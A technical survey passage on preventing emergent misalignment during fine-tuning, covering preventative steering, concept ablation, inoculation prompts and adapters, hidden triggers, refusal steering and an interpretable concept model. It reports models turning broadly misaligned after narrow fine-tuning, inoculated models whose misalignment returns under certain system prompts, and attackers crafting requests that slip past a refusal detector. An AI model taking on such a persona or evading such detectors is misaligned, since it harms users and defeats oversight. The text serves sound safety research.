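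Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves on subjects its training examples don't cover. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the original rate of such answers was 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a wider set of 48. Emergent misalignment is a demanding test of claim 3, that an intervention works on new kinds of input, because the training data and the test questions share no subject.

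Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors, tries to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait. A persona vector is a difference-in-means vector for a character trait such as sycophancy, built automatically from a short description of the trait. The trainer adds the vector for the *unwanted* trait to the activations throughout fine-tuning and stops adding it before deployment. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model then doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data, because the added vector already supplies the shift.

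Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), from Helena Casademunt and colleagues in the same year, removes the unwanted directions during fine-tuning instead:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted directions, so this is ordinary ablation applied to several directions at once. To find the unwanted directions, the trainer can run a trial fine-tune, compare the model's activations before and after, and have a person or a language model interpret the directions that changed most. This ablation also stops when training ends.

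It may seem strange that adding a trait and removing it could have the same result. Suppose the training examples fit best when the reading along a trait direction is 5, and the model's ordinary reading is 0. Suppose also that fine-tuning can learn a shift s that raises the reading on every input, not just on inputs like the examples. If the trainer supplies an amount b during training, then

training error = (5 − b − s)²

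| During training | Shift learned | Reading on an unrelated question afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention (b = 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Steering towards the trait (b = 5) | 0 | 0 |
| Removing the direction | 0 | 0 |
| Steering away from the trait (b = −5) | 10 | 10 |

When the trainer removes the direction, the reading is zero whatever s is, so a shift doesn't reduce the error and the model never learns one. The error remains, though, so training will reduce it in some other way, which may be a narrow habit confined to the examples or another direction that carries the same trait. Steering towards the trait, the other successful method, eliminates the error and so leaves nothing to learn.

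The last row describes a failure that has occurred in practice. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that when a Qwen2.5 model was steered away from its misalignment direction while being fine-tuned on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. This happened in three separate training runs, and matched random vectors caused no rise. The paper also reports that steering towards the direction during training didn't install the trait, which is consistent with the second row.

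### Results on unrelated questions

According to Drake and Eberstadt, CAFT reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder and about sixfold in the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, with no ablation during evaluation.

Nadaf got a stronger result with a related method on Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf ran the original model on identical answers under two system prompts, one presenting the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and used the differences in its activations to define a small subspace. Nadaf then removed this subspace at three layers throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, with none on any of 83 test prompts. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. The random subspace may have carried much less of the model's activity, though, and Nadaf didn't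 run a control matched for this.

The same operation did much less after training. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, the rate fell by only 36% of its value (95% interval 17% to 52%). Drake and Eberstadt ablated a direction from a model fine-tuned on medical advice and cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, about half. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar result for an honesty vector built from Llama 3.3 70B before the model was fine-tuned on risky financial advice. After fine-tuning, the vector still raised the honesty score from 46.2% to at least 74.6%, well above the model's 56.3% before fine-tuning, but it lowered the rate of misaligned answers only from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. This is a rare direct test of claim 7, survival of further training, and it supports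 the claim for the vector's effect on honesty but only partly for its effect on misalignment.

Prevention therefore looks more effective than repair, at least for this problem. A likely reason is that a trained disposition affects the output through several routes, and removing one direction blocks only some of them. Nadaf points out that the operation may also just be weaker at generation time.

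However, the experiment that eliminated misalignment also eliminated what the model was learning. Its score for giving the bad advice in the training data fell from 0.902 to zero. A method that prevented all learning would also prevent emergent misalignment. Losing the bad advice does no harm, but the same thing could happen to a skill that the trainer wants.

### Learning one trait without the other

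Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, designed a fairer test, in which every training example shows one trait the model should learn and one it should not. In one set-up, the examples were dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model should learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. There were nine such set-ups, on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. To put them on a common scale, the researchers calculated

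D = (d − d₀)/(d_safe − d₀)

U = (u − u₀)/(u_harmful − u₀)

Here d and u are the scores for the wanted and unwanted traits after training with the method, and d₀ and u₀ are the scores before any fine-tuning. The score d_safe is for the wanted trait after ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples, and u_harmful is for the unwanted trait after ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed ones. Suppose both traits start at zero, clean examples raise the use of French to 100%, and mixed ones raise misalignment to 40%. A method that gives 80% French and 10% misalignment has D = 0.8 and U = 0.25. A method that prevents all learning has D = 0 and U = 0, so it gets no credit for safety alone.

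On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting were among the best of the existing methods, and CAFT did worse. Inoculation prompting, the written counterpart of preventative steering, uses a training prompt that tells the model to show the unwanted trait. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) had reported that the single line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" substantially reduced emergent misalignment in several settings.

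The vector had an advantage where a prompt couldn't bring out the trait. In three such set-ups, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods. Preventative steering did well in two, where the unwanted traits were writing in a cipher and producing hate speech. It failed in the third, where the trait was sycophancy in a model without instruction training.

Riché and colleagues introduced their own method, the inoculation adapter. This is a small weight change, trained only on the unwanted trait, that the trainer attaches during fine-tuning and then discards. It gave better average trade-offs than preventative steering or CAFT, but the confidence intervals are too wide to extend the ranking beyond these nine set-ups. The CAFT result isn't an exact replication, because they took the unwanted directions from their adapter instead of from a trial fine-tune on the task. They gave preventative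 steering an advantage by choosing the best of three vectors in four of the set-ups.

Two narrower experiments suggest that success depends on which concepts the trainer removes. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) describes fine-tuning ClinicalBERT, a model for medical text, while blocking selected sparse autoencoder latents. Blocking latents for artefacts in the text improved the model's predictions, but blocking the same number of latents related to mortality made them worse. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tests whether using CAFT during training can remove the traces that training on synthetic documents leaves in a model's activations. Three small models were trained on such documents, on topics including cakes and the Kansas vote. CAFT reduced the traces modestly, but substantial ones remained in all three models.

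### Hidden triggers and other kinds of data

A trait that no longer appears in tests may still appear when the prompt resembles the training. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models fine-tuned with an inoculation prompt gave misaligned answers 2% of the time without a system prompt, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation. With some system prompts, the inoculated models' rate rose to 13%.

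Preventative steering should be less exposed to this, because it uses a vector and so there is no phrase for a user to repeat. But a prompt that evokes the trait could move the activations in a similar direction and act as a weak trigger. Riché and colleagues searched for triggers with prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or reused its keywords. Their wider search included models trained with preventative steering and CAFT, but they drew no separate conclusion about either method, so claim 5 remains open for both.

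Nadaf tested whether a weight edit had removed a model's misaligned disposition or only suppressed it. After editing the weights so that they no longer wrote to the misalignment subspace, Nadaf injected that subspace into the activations at increasing doses. If the edit had removed the disposition, bringing it back should have taken a larger dose, but the preference for misaligned answers began to rise at the same dose as in the unedited model. About 97% of the direction carrying the behaviour had re-formed inside the subspace that the edit had cleared. Researchers who claim to have removed a trait during training could run the same test on the trained model.

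It is also unclear whether one direction protects against several kinds of bad data. Nadaf found that the subspaces for four domains had an average overlap of 0.513, more than 600 times what chance would produce. Drake and Eberstadt computed a direction from each of four kinds of harmful training and found cosine similarities of only 0.03 to 0.27. Part of the disagreement comes from the measure. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for activations varying much more along some directions than others, which lowered the similarity between the financial-advice and sports-advice directions from 0.57 to 0.04.

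The behavioural evidence is mixed too. Ablating the direction found with insecure code did not reduce misalignment in a model misaligned by medical advice, which suggests separate directions. But Nadaf computed the subspace before any harmful fine-tuning, and removing it still prevented the misalignment. A trainer should therefore test a protective direction on a kind of harmful data that was not used to find it.

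Side effects on safety also need a separate test, since Riché and colleagues measured coherence but not general knowledge. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) has a good design to follow. It varies the steering strength from 0 to 3 and measures general knowledge, coherence and compliance with harmful requests at each strength. At 0 the method is ordinary fine-tuning, so a tester can separate the damage done by the vector from the damage done by the training data.

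### Protecting a behaviour from the vector

A finished model needs a different approach. If steering changes a behaviour that should stay the same, the experimenter can remove the overlap between the two directions. Let t be the vector for the target behaviour and c the vector for the protected one:

t′ = t − ((t·c)/(c·c)) c

The new vector t′ is perpendicular to c, so neither adding nor ablating it changes the reading along c. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the politeness vector was (3, 4) and formality lay along (1, 0). The formula gives t′ = (0, 4). Adding this to the activation (2, 1) gives (2, 5), which leaves formality at 2. Politeness rises to 5.2, compared with 7 under the original vector, so protecting formality weakens the effect on politeness.

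Partial orthogonalisation applies this idea to overrefusal, with refusal of harmful requests as the protected behaviour. According to Goyal and Daumé, the original evaluation covered the protected behaviour but not general abilities or safety under pressure, and under pressure the method lost about as much safety as the others did. The formula protects one reading at one layer. If refusal of a disguised request depends on another direction, or on how a later layer combines several directions, the formula does not protect it.

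A null-space constraint protects a set of inputs instead of a direction. Sprejer and colleagues describe AlphaSteer, which Sheng and colleagues published in 2025, as a constraint of this type that steers a model towards refusal while preserving its usefulness on harmless prompts. In general, such a method can take the form

h′ = h + MPh

The matrix P maps the activations of known harmless prompts to zero, much as AlphaEdit's matrix does for the keys of unrelated facts. The matrix M converts what remains of a harmful prompt's activation into a push towards refusal. Harmless prompts therefore get no push, and the strength of the push depends on the input.

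The method is weakest on harmful requests that resemble harmless ones. Suppose harmless prompts lie along the first of two axes, so that P keeps only the second coordinate. A plain harmful request at (1, 4) then gets a push of 4, and a disguised one at (3, 0.5) gets a push of 0.5. Usefulness on harmless prompts is evidence for claim 4, that related behaviour stays intact, but not that disguised requests get enough of a push. A tester would have to measure the size of the push on adversarial prompts, and on harmless prompts in languages that weren't used to compute P.

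### Steering only when a condition holds

Conditional steering leaves most inputs alone. A detector reads the activations, and the model adds the vector only if the reading passes a threshold θ:

h′ = h + a·v if q·h > θ

h′ = h otherwise

The direction q detects the condition and v produces the behaviour. Using separate directions makes good use of the discrepancy between predicting behaviour and controlling it, because a probe that steers badly can still detect when to apply another vector.

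Steering only when a detector flags a request can greatly reduce the effect on ordinary use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in a thousand is harmful, and that a detector used to trigger steering towards refusal flags 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 950 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones would be steered. More than 90% of the steering would be unnecessary, but it would affect only about 1% of requests, whereas an unconditional vector would affect all of them.

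Attackers can target the detector, which misses 50 of the harmful requests in this example. An attacker who finds out what those requests have in common can write more of them. The condition is even harder to define for a vector against overrefusal, because it should hold for harmless requests that look harmful but not for harmful ones that look harmless. A study of conditional steering should therefore report the detector's errors under adversarial prompts separately from the vector's effect when it is applied.

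Conditions that a model learns during training can also go wrong. Riché and colleagues tried two versions of their adapter with learned gates, which vary its strength from token to token. The gates helped the models keep the wanted trait, but both gated versions produced surprising triggers. The plain adapter had produced none in three set-ups. One gated version produced weak triggers in one of those set-ups, and the other produced clear triggers in two.

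### Choosing components by their causal role

A steering vector normally acts on the whole residual stream at a layer. An alternative is to steer only the attention heads or other components that mediate a behaviour. Generative causal mediation, a method from February 2026, selects these components by their causal effect on the behaviour rather than by how well they predict it.

To score components in this way, an experimenter can start with two prompts that produce contrasting replies, r₊ with the behaviour and r₋ without it. The experimenter patches one component's activations from the first prompt into a run on the second and measures

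effect = change in [log p(r₊) − log p(r₋)]

If copying one head raises this difference by 2 and copying another raises it by 0.1, the first head has a much larger effect on the behaviour, even if a probe detects the behaviour equally well from both. Scoring whole replies also suits behaviours such as sycophancy, which a single token rarely expresses.

Selection of this kind probably reduces side effects, since it leaves most of the model unchanged. The change is less certain to hold on new inputs. The athlete experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest that a component's role in the mechanism matters more than the size of its effect on the output.

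A causal role found with one operation also may not carry over to another. Removing Nadaf's subspace from the activations during training affected misalignment, but blocking weight updates along it left the misalignment rate at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block. In three published misaligned models, the matching component made up only 0.3% of the total weight change. An experimenter who selects components by copying activations therefore still needs to test steering them on prompts not used for the selection, and compare the results with steering the same number of randomly chosen components.

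### Models that compute through named concepts

All of these methods look for usable structure in a model that nobody trained to have it, whereas the company Guide Labs has tried to build the structure in. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that generates text by filling in masked tokens a block at a time. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. They then trained the model with a concept module between its last transformer layer and the matrix that turns activations into word scores.

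The module writes the final activation as a sum. In simplified form,

h = Σ cᵢeᵢ + r

where cᵢ is the activity of concept i, eᵢ is its direction, and r is everything that the named concepts don't cover. Because the output matrix is linear, the logit of a word y splits up exactly:

logit(y) = Σ cᵢ(eᵢ·w_y) + r·w_y

Here w_y is the row of the matrix for that word. A user steers the model by changing cᵢ and can calculate in advance how much each word's logit will change. A sparse autoencoder doesn't allow this calculation, because it only approximates the activations and later layers process the result in unknown ways. In Steerling, no transformer layer comes after the module, so no later layer can compensate for the change within the same step.

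Although the formula is exact, it doesn't guarantee exact control over the output. Suppose a hostility concept contributes 3 to the logit of an insult and the remainder r contributes 2. Setting hostility to zero leaves 2, so if the highest-scoring polite word has a logit of 1.5, the insult will still be more likely. In that case, information has bypassed the hostility concept through r. It could also reach the output through a related concept, such as contempt, that the user didn't think to suppress. The earlier layers remain as hard to interpret as in any transformer, and they can respond to the altered text by activating other concepts at the next step.

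Madsen and colleagues recognise that r can carry information past the concepts, and measure how much of the prediction goes through each. They trained models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of compute, and tracked four measures of interpretability. With more compute, the models predicted the concepts more accurately, separated them better from the remainder, sent more of the prediction through them, and matched their labels more closely. According to the developer's own figures, the bypass therefore shrinks with scale but doesn't close. None of the four measures shows whether suppressing a concept still works on unfamiliar inputs or under attack.

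The design reduces the model's ability moderately. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute, and in the scaling experiments the penalty stayed roughly constant as the models grew. The larger obstacle is that a developer has to adopt the design before training begins. An auditor can't add it to an existing frontier model, and an operator who wants to control a concept outside the library has to search for a direction in r.
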